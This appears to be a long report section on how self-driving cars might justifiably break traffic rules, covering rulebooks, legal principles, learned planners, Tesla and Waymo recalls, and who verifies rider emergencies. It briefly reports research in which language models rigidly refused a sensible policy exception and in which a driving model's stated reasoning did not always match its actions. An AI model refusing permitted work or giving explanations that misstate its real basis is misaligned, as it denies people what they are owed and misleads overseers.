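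*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) deals with the approximations that fast planning requires. The algorithm divides the possible ways of driving into regions and tests one point in each. For example, if the collision risk at that point is 5 per cent and can't vary by more than 2 percentage points within the region, every option in the region has a risk of at least 3 per cent. If the algorithm has already found an option with a 2 per cent risk, and the threshold is 1 per cent, it can discard the whole region. The algorithm can stop at any time and report how far its answer might be from the best one.

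That guarantee depends on knowing how quickly the risk can change. In a swerve, a slightly different steering angle can turn a near miss into a collision, so the limit set on the rate of change may have to be very high for the guarantee to hold. The algorithm would then discard few regions and take longer to find a good answer. Wongpiromsarn tested the algorithm on an artificial problem with a known solution and on a simulated motorway merge, with separate rules for collisions, hard braking by the car behind, following distance and comfort.

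All these methods need someone to decide the order of the rules. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of simulated driving tests, places rules in groups so that engineers can move a whole group at once. It presents its own orderings only as baselines, because different driving situations need different priorities. It also proposes an algorithm that swaps groups until the rulebook agrees as closely as possible with people's judgements of sample trajectories. This could help settle an order for everyday driving. For the order to cover emergencies, people would need to judge those too, and their answers may depend on whether they imagine themselves in the car or on the pavement.

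### Exceptional driving principles

D'Amato and colleagues offer an order of their own, which they derive from American law. The group includes Chris Gerdes, who had earlier written with Thornton about putting ethics into vehicle control. The car must maintain its duty of care to every road user, then actively avoid harm, then follow the traffic code. It may set part of the code aside only if:

- this is necessary to avoid an imminent collision or make it less severe;
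- the car can't avoid the collision while obeying the rules;
- the car predicts that obeying them would do greater harm;
- the manoeuvre doesn't breach the duty of care to anybody else.

The planner therefore treats traffic law as a hard constraint that it can lift only in defined circumstances, and it can never lift the duty of care to uninvolved people.

One way to program this choice is to define three zones around the car. The outermost is the comfort envelope. If everyone else stays outside it, the car can respond to them without an unpleasant jolt. The next is the duty of care envelope, which marks the smallest distance from another road user that still counts as reasonable care. That distance depends on speed, weather and whether the other person is in a vehicle or on foot. The innermost is the collision envelope, which is the car itself plus a margin for sensor error. A collision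 counts as imminent when the planner predicts that something will enter this zone.

When the pedestrian steps out, the planner first searches for a legal trajectory that avoids the collision and keeps a proper distance from everyone. If it can't find one, it allows the car to pass closer to the pedestrian, who is already in danger, but not to anyone else. If that fails too, it may consider illegal trajectories, but only ones that keep a proper distance from everyone else and end with the car driving legally again or safely stopped. As a last resort, the car brakes and steers as hard as it can to reduce the impact, without endangering anyone else.

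These principles allow the car to cross an empty lane, just as the rulebook did. They forbid it from mounting the kerb, because that would bring the bystander inside the duty of care envelope. If an oncoming car blocks the other lane, the car has to brake, though it will still hit the pedestrian. It would have to do the same even if braking slowed it only to 40 km/h and mounting the kerb gave the bystander only a 2 per cent chance of a minor injury.

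That is hard to accept if the pedestrian is likely to die. The paper defends it by arguing that each person has a right to reasonable care, which the car may not take away to improve the result for somebody else. In practice, it also means that the planner doesn't have to predict who would be injured and how badly, which no current system can do reliably, and that people who had nothing to do with a crash aren't drawn into it.

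The car's choice depends heavily on the size of the duty of care envelope. If engineers require the car to stay 1.5 m from a cyclist and the available gap is 1 m, the car is not allowed to swerve past, even if it would comfortably miss the cyclist. D'Amato and colleagues warn that an overly cautious envelope can take away the car's means of escape. They note that the following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is considerably longer than the law requires, so it would be a poor choice for setting the envelope.

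### Emergencies without a collision

The principles barely address harm that doesn't come from a crash. A heart attack is not an imminent collision, so the car must keep to the speed limit on the way to hospital. The requirement to return to legal driving by the end of the planned trajectory would also rule out speeding there, because a planner typically looks about ten seconds ahead and the drive takes more than eight minutes even when speeding.

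The authors reason that there is no clear legal defence for breaking an explicit rule unless somebody is about to come to harm, but they count only collisions as harm, although a heart attack can be just as imminent. The law they rely on is broader. Florida's conditions for necessity refer to a danger or emergency of any kind, and the paper cites Dutch decisions that accept running a red light for an injured passenger.

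The car's options for escaping an attacker depend, oddly, on whether a collision is imminent. If a driver tries to ram the car, a collision is imminent, so the car may cross a line or speed up to avoid it. Once it is clear, it must obey the speed limit again, even if the other driver is following and will soon catch up. If the attacker is on foot with a gun, there is no collision to avoid, so the car may leave only by driving legally. It also must not push forward into somebody standing in front of it.

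In the ambulance case, a car at a red light must normally wait, since the rule is explicit and nobody is about to crash. Where the traffic code leaves room for judgement, the principles allow the car to interpret it to help other people get through, as long as the risk is reasonable. For example, the car could treat a double-parked van as an obstruction and cross the centre line to pass it.

Replacing "imminent collision" with "imminent death or serious injury" would cover the heart attack and the gunman, but it would make the principles much less simple. A planner can predict a collision from positions and speeds, but it can't use them to predict whether a passenger with chest pain will die. The ban on endangering anyone new would also have to change, because speeding through a town slightly increases the risk to everyone on the route. The paper favors keeping cars within the written law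 and asking regulators to change rules that work badly, so that the public can see who made the decision.

### A publicly set goal function

Reed and colleagues would let the car weigh these harms, but with values that a government has set. They propose an ethical goal function, a formula that scores each possible action by how well it serves what society wants. The car would choose the action with the highest score. Citizens and interested organisations would help shape the function, and legislators would enact it. Different regions could have different functions and update them as they learned from experience.

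The function would depend on more than the final outcome. It could also include who is acting, what they do and how the event unfolds, so it might rate running over a bystander as worse than failing to stop for a pedestrian, even if the injuries were the same. A legislature could in principle include much of what D'Amato and colleagues want, but as a very heavy weight in the function instead of a ban.

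Reed and colleagues reject letting passengers choose. An earlier proposal would give each car an "ethical knob" with altruistic, impartial and egoistic settings. They object that this places a heavy responsibility on passengers, since choosing the egoistic setting might lead to a pedestrian's death. If manufacturers chose instead, cars of different brands might behave differently in the same emergency.

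A goal function can handle the hospital case, which the exceptional driving principles exclude. A crude version would take the healthy life that the patient gains and subtract what other people are expected to lose. With the figures for a stroke patient in section 4, counting only deaths, the best speed for the 10 km trip would be about 137 km/h. That speed is absurd on a road with a 50 km/h limit, and far outside the range in which the crash-risk formula is reliable. A usable function would need a cap on speed, and probably other constraints that no benefit to the passenger could override.

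No government has published a function for weighing the harms a car's possible actions could cause, and Reed and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that ethicists, lawyers and legislators had not supplied one. It would need a list of the harms that count, a weight for each, and reasonable estimates of how likely each action is to cause them. Regulators would also need a way to test whether a car followed the function, including when its sensor readings were uncertain.

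Agreeing on the weights may be the hardest part. Reed and colleagues reviewed responses to the Law Commission's consultation, which had 178 respondents. Some opposed speeding in any circumstances. Others would allow it briefly, for example to finish overtaking before an oncoming car arrived, and suggested a maximum of five or ten seconds. None thought cars should go much faster than the speed limit, and they didn't support speeding simply because a passenger asked. A majority would let a car mount the kerb as a last resort to avoid a collision, and a small majority would let it do so slowly to make way for an emergency vehicle. About a third would let a car mount the kerb to keep traffic moving.

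There was more agreement at a 2021 conference on automated driving, where everyone who answered an online poll thought cars should put safety before comfort or travel time. But that priority doesn't settle what a car should do in an emergency. The man with chest pain may be safer if he arrives sooner, and the poll didn't cover how much danger to pedestrians would be acceptable in return.

A government could start with something smaller than a complete goal function. Wongpiromsarn suggests that a regulator might specify a rulebook for judging drives afterwards, and designers would add risk measures for planning. For a car blocking an ambulance at a red light, the regulator would have to decide whether making way for the ambulance outranks obeying the light. It would also have to set the acceptable risk of a collision as the car crosses the stop line, because a company could otherwise set that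 risk so low that its cars never moved.

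## Can a car learn the exceptions from data?

Human drivers cross solid lines to avoid fallen branches and edge over stop lines to let ambulances pass, without consulting a ranked list of rules. If a planner could learn this from recordings of people driving, nobody would have to write each exception or decide where it ranks. Many driving systems now learn at least part of their planning from such recordings, but the recordings also contain many violations that drivers had no good reason to commit.

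### What a planner learns by imitation

The basic method is imitation learning. Engineers record what a car's sensors detected at each moment and the trajectory its human driver then followed. A neural network, which is a large formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, takes the sensor data and produces a trajectory. A training program measures the difference between the two trajectories, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it, and repeats this over millions of recordings. The trained network slows the car at stop signs because the drivers in the recordings slowed down there, even though no engineer wrote a rule about stop signs.

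Suppose six in ten drivers roll through one type of empty junction at 8 km/h and the other four stop. If engineers train the network to minimise the squared difference between its speed and the drivers' speeds, its best output is the average, 4.8 km/h, which no driver chose. If the network instead estimates how likely each behaviour is, and the planner picks the more likely one, the car rolls through every time and so breaks the rule more often than the people it learned from.

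Justified violations are much rarer than unjustified ones. In a hypothetical set of recordings of 10 million cars reaching a red light, about 10,000 drivers, or one in 1,000, run the light through impatience or inattention. In 100 of the recordings, an ambulance is stuck behind the car, and 60 of those drivers creep over the line to let it pass. Only about 0.6 per cent of the illegal crossings are justified.

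The network could still learn the difference in principle, because most drivers with an ambulance behind them crossed and hardly any of the others did. But fitting 100 recordings out of 10 million barely reduces the total gap. Sixty crossings may also be too few to show whether the siren mattered, or the empty junction, or something irrelevant that happened to be in view. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network whose input images include the dashboard brake light. It may learn to brake when the light is on, although the light comes on only because the driver has braked.

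The hospital case is worse because the data doesn't include the driver's reason. A father rushing a sick child to hospital appears in the recordings only as a man driving 70 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, so the planner learns from his justified speeding to speed in general.

Engineers can make the training program count each of the 60 good crossings 1,000 times, but someone first has to find them and decide that they were justified. Engineers can also use formulas like those in section 6 to remove illegal driving from the data, but a filter that removes every crossing on red removes the 60 good examples along with the 10,000 bad ones.

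Imitating human drivers has not been enough even for ordinary driving. In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), Waymo's researchers trained a network on 30 million examples of human driving and still had to add artificial near-crashes and penalties for hitting things or leaving the road. Penalties can teach a car what good drivers avoid, but engineers have to choose the size of each penalty, so they still have to rank one rule against another.

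### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla deliberately programmed some cars to make rolling stops, a habit a car might also pick up from human drivers. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which contains Tesla's own account, describes a function released in October 2020 to people testing Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software. Despite its name, the software requires a driver to watch the road at all times. The function let the car roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h).

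The function worked only if the driver had enabled it and the car was approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph. The car also had to have a good enough view and detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, and every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any of these conditions wasn't met, the car stopped completely.

This was quite a careful specification. It resembles the solid-line exception in section 6, but its only purpose was to save a few seconds. After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 vehicles and disabled the function with a software update. It knew of no related collisions. Because a programmer had written the exception, the regulator could discuss its exact conditions and Tesla could switch it off.

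The cars could still fail to stop fully after Tesla removed the function. A year later Tesla recalled all 362,758 vehicles with the software, and Fortune (2023) listed incomplete stops among the faults, along with driving straight from turn-only lanes.

### Waymo's school buses

Waymo's recall of December 2025 is closer to the ambulance case, because the problem began with a feature meant to help other vehicles get through. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. From September 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on while the signals were still active.

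NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. Waymo had designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including public and school buses. That feature had caused no such trouble until a software release of 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. Some cars then wrongly determined that they were holding up the school bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of its way.

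The car was therefore applying a reasonable exception in the wrong place. Engineers had let clearing the way take priority over staying put, and the flaw had no visible effect until another part of the software changed. A company that lets its cars cross a red light for ambulances could make the same mistake. It would need to test that exception again after each change to the prediction software, even if nobody had edited the exception.

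Waymo identified the behaviour in October. Between 5 and 17 November, it updated the software in 3,067 vehicles so that they no longer put making way ahead of waiting for the bus. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025) reports that Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes, so this fault may not explain all of them. The recall covered software for driverless operation, in which no human driver can overrule a wrong decision.

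### Tesla's red lights and wrong lanes

Nobody outside Tesla knows what caused the violations in the third case. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most involved cars that ran red lights or drove into oncoming traffic lanes. In six of the crashes, the car had entered a junction on red, and in at least some incidents it had first come to a complete stop.

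Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. This suggests that something about the junction caused the problem, perhaps how the car read its signals, and makes a general tendency to run red lights a less likely explanation there, though the reports don't settle the cause. According to Tesla's release notes, version 12 of the software, which reached customers in early 2024, replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving with a single neural network trained on millions of video clips. Such a network could have learned some violations from human drivers, but it could also have mistaken a red light for a green one.

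A human driver was supposed to supervise throughout and remained legally responsible, so NHTSA is examining whether the car acted too unexpectedly for the driver to intervene in time. In December 2025, it asked Tesla for the cause of the violations and a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*). It also asked how far cars had driven with the software on. Without that distance, NHTSA can learn little from the 58 reports about how often the violations happen.

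Tesla told NHTSA in January 2026 that it still had 8,313 records to review by hand, and the agency extended the deadline for some answers to 23 February (NHTSA, 2026). Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reported in April that the two sides had held a series of meetings. The agency had upgraded another Tesla investigation in March, which it describes as concerning poor visibility. It appears to have announced no outcome for the traffic-violation investigation, and UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* mentioned none in October 2026.

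The petition in that headline concerns an allegation, so far supported by three videos, that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) counts four incidents and no crashes in a fleet of roughly 1,000. The agency has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate, according to Lambert's *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (2026).

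| Behaviour | Programmed, learned or unknown | Human supervising? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla rolling stops | Programmed | Yes | Recall; function disabled |
| Waymo passing school buses | Programmed feature, triggered by a change to prediction | Not in driverless operation | Recall; priorities changed |
| Tesla red lights and wrong lanes | Unknown | Yes | Investigation, no published finding |
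| Tesla robotaxis in school zones | Unknown, and not yet established | Not stated | Petition under review |

None of these cases shows a car learning a violation from human drivers. The main reason to think that cars trained to imitate people will copy their bad habits is how the training works. The Tesla investigation could support that argument or reveal a different fault.

### Adding a language model

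Driving recordings contain few emergencies, but books and websites describe many. This is one reason engineers have begun to give self-driving cars language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, and vision-language models, which also take images. A model trained on text about ambulances and heart attacks might give a car useful information about a scene that doesn't appear in the recordings.

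The simplest arrangement puts the model beside an ordinary planner. Manas and colleagues describe a system that uses vision and language software to identify the applicable traffic rules, then removes any manoeuvre that would break them, such as overtaking in a no-passing zone. The experimental language-model adviser mentioned in section 6 looks up the relevant law and also separates binding rules from advisory guidance, much as Britain's Highway Code does with "must" and "should".

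Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast system that processes sensor data and a vision-language model that helps with unusual scenes. In its example, a vehicle is burning ahead, and the model can recognise the fire as a reason to take another route even though there may be room to pass.

Other designs put the model inside the planner. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) takes camera images and produces both a trajectory and a short written explanation for it, such as slowing because a cyclist is merging. Nvidia reported that this took 99 milliseconds, which could be fast enough for a swerve. If a larger model needed two seconds, a car at 50 km/h would travel 28 m in that time. That would be too slow for a swerve but fast enough to decide how to respond to an ambulance waiting behind the car.

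### Results on rare scenes

In 2025, Waymo released *WOD-E2E*, a test set of rare driving scenes. It has 4,021 recorded segments, about 12 hours in all, of situations that make up less than 0.03 per cent of everyday driving. People rated possible trajectories out of 10, and a planner scores well if its own trajectory is close to one they rated highly. The winner of that year's competition, a vision-language model called Poutine, scored 7.99. Rowe and colleagues, who built it, reported that an earlier version scored 8.12 on a separate set of scenes, nearly matching the human drivers.

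That is impressive for a planner facing unusual scenes. But the planner never controls a car in this test, so it never has to respond to the results of its own choices. It could also average near 8 while failing every scene in which the best manoeuvre is illegal, if such scenes are rare. If they made up 1 per cent of the test and the planner scored zero on all of them, its average would fall by less than 0.1.

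In Nvidia's tests on difficult scenes, Alpamayo-R1, which writes out its reasoning, planned up to 12 per cent more accurately than a version that produced only trajectories. This supports putting reasoning into the planner, but the tests measured accuracy as closeness to a recorded trajectory. If the recorded driver waited at a red light with an ambulance behind him, a planner that also waits counts as accurate.

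### Do language models know when to make an exception?

Experiments outside driving give more direct evidence. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025), DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral compared language models' decisions with people's in cases where following a stated policy made little sense. In one scenario, the task is to buy flour for no more than $10, but the flour costs $10.01. Most people would buy it anyway, but the models tended to refuse. Telling the models to apply an ethical framework didn't help, and asking them to reason step by step helped only slightly.

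Further training worked much better, particularly when the examples included people's explanations as well as their decisions. The models then made more human-like choices in new scenarios too. This suggests collecting drivers' reasons along with their trajectories when training a self-driving car. An engineer could ask the 60 drivers who made way for the ambulance and the 40 who stayed put to explain their choices.

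*When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) tested models on rules such as not cutting in line. The researchers had a model answer questions about the rule's purpose and about who would be worse or better off if somebody broke it. With this method, the model predicted people's judgements better than the best existing model, by about six points on a standard accuracy score. Those questions are close to the ones a jury asks about necessity. The models of 2022 were far weaker than current ones, so the exact score matters less than the method.

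Both experiments gave the models the relevant facts in writing, but a car has to work out from its sensors whether the ambulance is really stuck and whether the junction is clear. A mistake in a shopping task costs a cent, while a car that wrongly crosses on red may kill somebody. A company can't assume that a model which makes sensible exceptions in written scenarios will also make them on the road.

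### Do Reed and colleagues' objections still hold?

In 2021, Reed and colleagues raised three objections to letting a car work out correct behaviour from examples.

They first objected that no dataset can include every possibility, particularly since crashes are rare. This is still true, though language models weaken the objection somewhat because their training text covers situations that driving recordings don't. But a general description of an ambulance isn't enough to work out how far a car can creep into a particular junction, and section 5 showed how hard it is to test cars on events they seldom encounter.

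Their second objection was that a car trained on examples doesn't learn the values behind them, so it has no principles to apply in a new situation. The objection is strong against a planner trained only on trajectories, since trajectories don't include the reasons for the driving. It is weaker against models trained on text and explanations, which can generate an explanation of what a red light is for and handled some new exceptions in the 2025 experiment. It is still uncertain how reliably such an explanation affects what the car does.

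The last objection was that such a system can't explain or justify its actions. The practical problem for Reed and colleagues was that an injured person may have to prove negligence, or show exactly how it caused the injury. Current models can produce an explanation for any manoeuvre, but it may not be the true one. Nvidia reported that extra training made Alpamayo-R1's actions 37 per cent more consistent with its stated reasoning, so the two had not always matched. A court would still need the car's measurements and tests of what the planner does when one of them changes. For example, if engineers delete the ambulance from the recording and the car crosses on red just as readily, then it was not crossing because of the ambulance.

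Hand-written code makes this much easier. Tesla could list the exact conditions for a rolling stop. Waymo's engineers found the cause of its fault within about a month of the first known incident, even though the fault involved two interacting parts of the software. A company that can't do the same for a learned planner has a weak case for letting it break traffic law.

### When a rule check blocks the right manoeuvre

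Many engineers therefore combine learning with explicit rules. In the system that Huang and colleagues built, described in section 7, the learned program only helps score an ordinary planner's trajectories. It learned from how well each drive obeyed formal traffic rules, not how closely it matched a human driver, so its training did not reward copying human violations. But a program trained this way can learn only the exceptions that engineers include in the rules, and the researchers left out some exceptions to the rule about driving faster than traffic on the left because their recordings lacked the ramps and broad lane markings involved.

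In the opposite arrangement, a learned planner proposes a trajectory and explicit rules check it. A strict rule against passing a school bus with its stop arm out would have prevented Waymo's violations, provided the car recognised the bus and its signals. But if the planner and the check use the same sensor software, an error in that software affects both. If it misclassifies a red light as green, for example, the planner proposes driving on and the check approves it.

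A strict check also blocks the right manoeuvre when that manoeuvre is illegal. The hard constraint in section 7 had the same effect when it kept the car in its lane and made it hit the pedestrian. If the check runs only after the planner has chosen to swerve, the delay makes the impact worse, so the check should examine the alternatives while the planner is still choosing.

Engineers can add exceptions to the check, but it then has to distinguish a few justified violations from many unjustified ones. If the learned planners in a fleet proposed 1,000 illegal manoeuvres a year, of which 990 were copied habits or errors and 10 were justified, a strict check would block them all. A check with exceptions might approve 95 per cent of the justified manoeuvres and mistakenly approve 2 per cent of the unjustified ones. It would let through about 10 justified manoeuvres and 20 unjustified ones, so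 two-thirds of the violations it allowed would be mistakes. Unjustified manoeuvres would outnumber justified ones unless the check mistakenly approved less than about 1 per cent of the unjustified ones.

Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Accepting twenty needless crossings of an empty lane may be justified if it keeps ten people from being hit, but accepting twenty needless runs through busy red lights would not be. A company could therefore keep the check strict for stopped school buses, which a car hardly ever has good reason to pass, and allow carefully defined exceptions for solid lines.

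A check can only approve or reject what the planner proposes. If making way for an ambulance is so rare in the recordings that the learned planner never proposes it, the car will wait at the red light even if the check would have allowed it to move. Engineers would have to add a slow move over the stop line to the planner's options and write the conditions under which the check approves it.

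## Who decides that an emergency is real?

A car's road sensors can detect an ambulance or an imminent collision, but they can't detect a blocked artery or whether a man hammering on the window means to hurt anyone. In the hospital and escape cases, somebody has to report the emergency before an exception can apply.

The table compares the candidates. The times are rough estimates.

| Decider | Speed | Judges best | Main weakness |
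|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Seconds | Pain, fear, what has just happened | May lie, panic or be unconscious |
| Cabin cameras | Seconds | Visible events, such as a collapse or a weapon | Can't tell sleep from illness |
| Remote assistance | A minute or so, longer if many cars call at once | What the passenger says and how they look | Works for the company that sells the ride |
| Emergency dispatcher | A few minutes | Symptoms, and how far away the nearest ambulance is | Has to assume the worst when unsure |
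| Police | Several minutes to arrive | Threats, once an officer is there | Often too late, and possible to impersonate |

### What happens now when a rider needs help

Robotaxi companies mostly let riders and the emergency services decide whether an emergency is real. A Waymo rider can call 911 or reach support staff through the car's tablet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders*. Riders with Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, can press an emergency call button overhead, on the screen or in the app, and staff then contact the emergency services if necessary. Waymo's staff can also change the destination to a hospital (see section 1), but the car still drives there at a lawful speed.

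A lawful drive is sometimes fast enough in an emergency. On 8 December 2025, a woman in labour was on her way to a San Francisco hospital in a Waymo when support staff noticed "unusual activity" in the car. They called her, found out what was happening and phoned 911 while the car kept going (6abc's *Passenger gives birth in Waymo on way to San Francisco hospital* (2025)). The baby was born in the car, which reached the hospital before the emergency services did (Har's *A San Francisco woman just gave birth in a Waymo robotaxi* (2025)). The staff's decision was easy because she had already chosen the hospital as her destination. If she had been going home, somebody would have had to choose between diverting the car and stopping to wait for an ambulance.

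Most alarms turn out to be less serious than they first seem. In Waymo's first nine months in Austin, the city recorded 99 emergency calls about riders who had fallen asleep and wouldn't respond. If the remote assistant can't tell whether a rider is breathing, Austin's dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack. Only about 3 per cent of calls about unresponsive riders end with a trip to hospital, or roughly three of the 99. If Waymo had sent all 99 cars speeding to hospital, about 96 of the trips would have been unnecessary.

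Nobody was lying in these cases. The staff were watching through a camera and couldn't shake the rider's shoulder, as a taxi driver could. Waiting to be sure can also be dangerous. In Los Angeles, firefighters woke one rider nearly an hour after his six-minute trip had ended, because a remote assistant had tried repeatedly to rouse him before calling 911. He was only asleep, but if he had been having a stroke, he would have lost more than 15 times the 3.4 minutes that speeding saves in section 4. Calling earlier would help a stroke patient far more than driving faster, though it would also send more ambulance crews to people who are asleep.

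### What cabin cameras can and can't settle

Cameras are most useful when the emergency is visible. In September 2026, Waymo told San Francisco police that two young riders were handling a rifle. Officers stopped the car and found a loaded rifle, according to Tom's Hardware's *Waymo robotaxi calls cops on riders handling loaded AR-style ghost gun*. In an earlier case, two 15-year-olds were allegedly drinking and firing toy guns from a Waymo when the company disabled the car and alerted the police. *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, 2026) describes the unease this caused.

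Illness is harder to see. More sensors might help, but Apple warns that even its watch, which records the heart's electrical activity, can't detect a heart attack. Closer monitoring also affects every passenger. If one trip in 10,000 is a medical emergency, the company has to monitor 9,999 healthy passengers to find one who is ill.

### How many requests would be real?

A passenger with chest pain is the fastest source of information about it, and sometimes the only one. Whether a car can act on his word alone depends on how many other people would falsely claim the same thing.

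Suppose, using invented figures, that one trip in 10,000 is a real medical emergency and that on one trip in 1,000 somebody falsely claims one, by mistake or to get home sooner. Suppose also that somebody checks each claim and accepts 95 per cent of the real ones and 10 per cent of the false ones.

| Per million trips | Real | False | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
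| Requests that pass the check | 95 | 100 | 49% |

False claims are ten times as common as real ones, so although the check rejects nine in ten of them, about half of the cars it allows to speed are carrying someone who doesn't need to. For 90 per cent of approved claims to be real, the check would have to reject about 99 per cent of false ones.

Speeding may still be worthwhile. In section 4, it did more good than harm if the patient gained more than 1.2 minutes of healthy life for each minute saved. If only a share q of requests is real, the real patients' gains must also outweigh the risk from false requests, so the break-even point rises to 1.2/q minutes, which is 13 minutes without the check and 2.5 minutes with it. A stroke patient who gains two days of healthy life per minute saved is far above both.

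The check matters more on section 4's cautious figures, which are based on ambulance crashes and put the break-even point at 1.5 hours. The break-even point rises to about 17 hours without the check and just over three hours with it. The average stroke patient may gain only about nine hours, so on these figures speeding does more good than harm only if somebody checks the claims.

False claims would also become more common once passengers learned that they worked, as section 2 noted. With ten times as many, the same check would pass 95 real requests and 1,000 false ones, and the share of approved requests that were real would fall back to 9 per cent.

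I think this favours a small allowance for speeding. Over 10 km, driving at 60 km/h instead of 50 saves two minutes, and driving at 70 saves 3.4. By Elvik and colleagues' formula, the first 10 km/h of that 20 km/h increase adds less than a third of the extra deaths but provides more than half the time saved. Passengers also have less reason to lie to save two minutes. A company could therefore let the car drive slightly over the limit once its staff had spoken to the passenger, and require a dispatcher's confirmation for anything faster. Running red lights is harder to allow in small amounts, since drivers with a green light don't expect cross traffic at any speed.

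A penalty might reduce false claims. Waymo already charges riders $50 for cleaning up a mess they report and $100 if the next passenger finds it first. But charging for every false alarm would also punish riders who honestly mistook indigestion for a heart attack, and somebody having a real heart attack might hesitate to press the button. The charge would have to be limited to riders who can be shown to have lied, and that will usually be hard to prove.

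### Who should check the claim?

Remote assistance staff can respond first. They can look at the passenger, ask questions and change the destination. But they work for the company, which would probably get more blame for a crash at 70 km/h than for a patient who arrived three minutes late, so they may be too reluctant to approve speeding. They can also be overwhelmed, as they were in the San Francisco blackout.

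An emergency dispatcher is better placed to make the final decision. Dispatchers question callers about symptoms every day and do not profit from the fare. They also know whether an ambulance is three minutes away or 30, which largely determines whether the car should make the trip at all. But they judge by telephone, so they will sometimes approve a fast trip for a patient who is less ill than he sounded.

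The extra work for dispatchers looks manageable. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, according to the Bosnian news site Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu*. At the invented rates above, that many rides would produce about 550 requests a week across all its cities. If the company's staff did the first check, dispatchers would receive about 98 of them.

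The police have more authority over traffic than a dispatcher but seldom reach an emergency in time. They may also have no direct way to use that authority. In Phoenix on 20 November 2026, a Waymo began to inch forward after police tape fell in front of it. An officer stepped out and signalled it to stop, and it did. But the officer had to contact Waymo's support staff to make it leave, and it then backed up and took another route (FOX 10 Phoenix's *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix*). If the car obeyed more complicated hand signals, the officer would not have to call support, but the car might also obey somebody in a fake uniform.

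### When somebody attacks the car

In January 2026, Doug Fulop and two other passengers were riding through San Francisco in a Waymo when a man began punching its windows and tried to lift it. He shouted that he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot. The passengers called 911 and Waymo. Waymo's staff said they would not direct the car away while somebody was standing nearby, and that the passengers would be all right with the doors locked. After about six minutes, bystanders distracted the man, and he moved far enough away for the car to drive off. Griffith reports in *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* that the police arrived shortly afterwards.

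In a worse attack on 9 May, two men stopped a Waymo carrying Sherman Watson at a junction in the same city, and one grabbed its bumper. Remote staff reportedly refused Watson's request to move the car while the men smashed its windows and climbed on it, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* (2026). Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that Waymo's cars can sound their horns, but Watson couldn't get his to do so during the roughly ten-minute attack. He thought he was going to die, and may have been cut by glass.

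Waymo has given similar advice for years. In 2024, after a man tried to cover a car's sensors, the company told the couple inside that riders should stay in the vehicle if a pedestrian attacks it (ABC7 News' *SF couple describes feeling 'trapped' riding in Waymo driverless car*). The same year, two men stood in front of Amina Green's Waymo and harassed her for a few minutes. The screen showed a message that help would come shortly, or words to that effect, according to KQED. Waymo called such incidents "exceedingly rare".

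Some riders think the car's restraint protected them. In Los Angeles, five men on electric bikes surrounded a Waymo and banged on its windows for about five minutes before giving up. The passenger, Anders Sorman-Nilsson, told Griffith that a human driver might have panicked and made things worse, or made him hand over his wallet. Green still preferred Waymo to ride-hailing drivers who had made her uncomfortable. Waymo now advertises on this theme, and in *Waymo's Latest Play To Win Over Humans To Driverless Taxis*, Chemello (2026) is uneasy about the ads' appeal to women's safety.

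None of these riders reported a serious injury, which somewhat supports the advice to stay behind locked doors. But five or six incidents can't show that the advice is safe. Its safety also depends on what the attacker is carrying, since a car window may hold up against fists for several minutes but won't stop a bullet.

A car that drives at people whenever a passenger reports a threat would be much more dangerous than one that speeds whenever a passenger reports chest pain, because a false report of an attack puts one person in front of the car at a large risk, while a false report of chest pain spreads a small risk over everyone on the route. A passenger could falsely report an attack to force a way through a protest or to run over somebody he was arguing with. He could also report one honestly and be wrong, as the passenger in *Conway* was when he mistook two police officers for attackers.

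The Autopian's *Waymo Incident That Trapped Harassed Passengers In Car* asks whether the legal standards for self-defence can sensibly apply to a machine, and argues that society should set the threshold because companies are focused on profit. For much the same reason, Santoni de Sio wanted a public authority to decide. Until a public authority does, the company's own policy applies, and Waymo's policy is for the car to stay still if anyone is close.

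That policy could be narrower without letting the car hit anyone. If a man is at the side window and the road ahead is empty, the car could pull away slowly, stopping if he holds on or steps in front. At 5 km/h it would move about 4 m in three seconds, enough to leave him behind if he doesn't follow. At a red light, it could cross the line when the junction is clear. Letting the car drive away from people is far easier to defend than letting it drive through them, but it would have helped Fulop only when his attacker was beside the car, and it wouldn't have helped Watson while a man was gripping the bumper.

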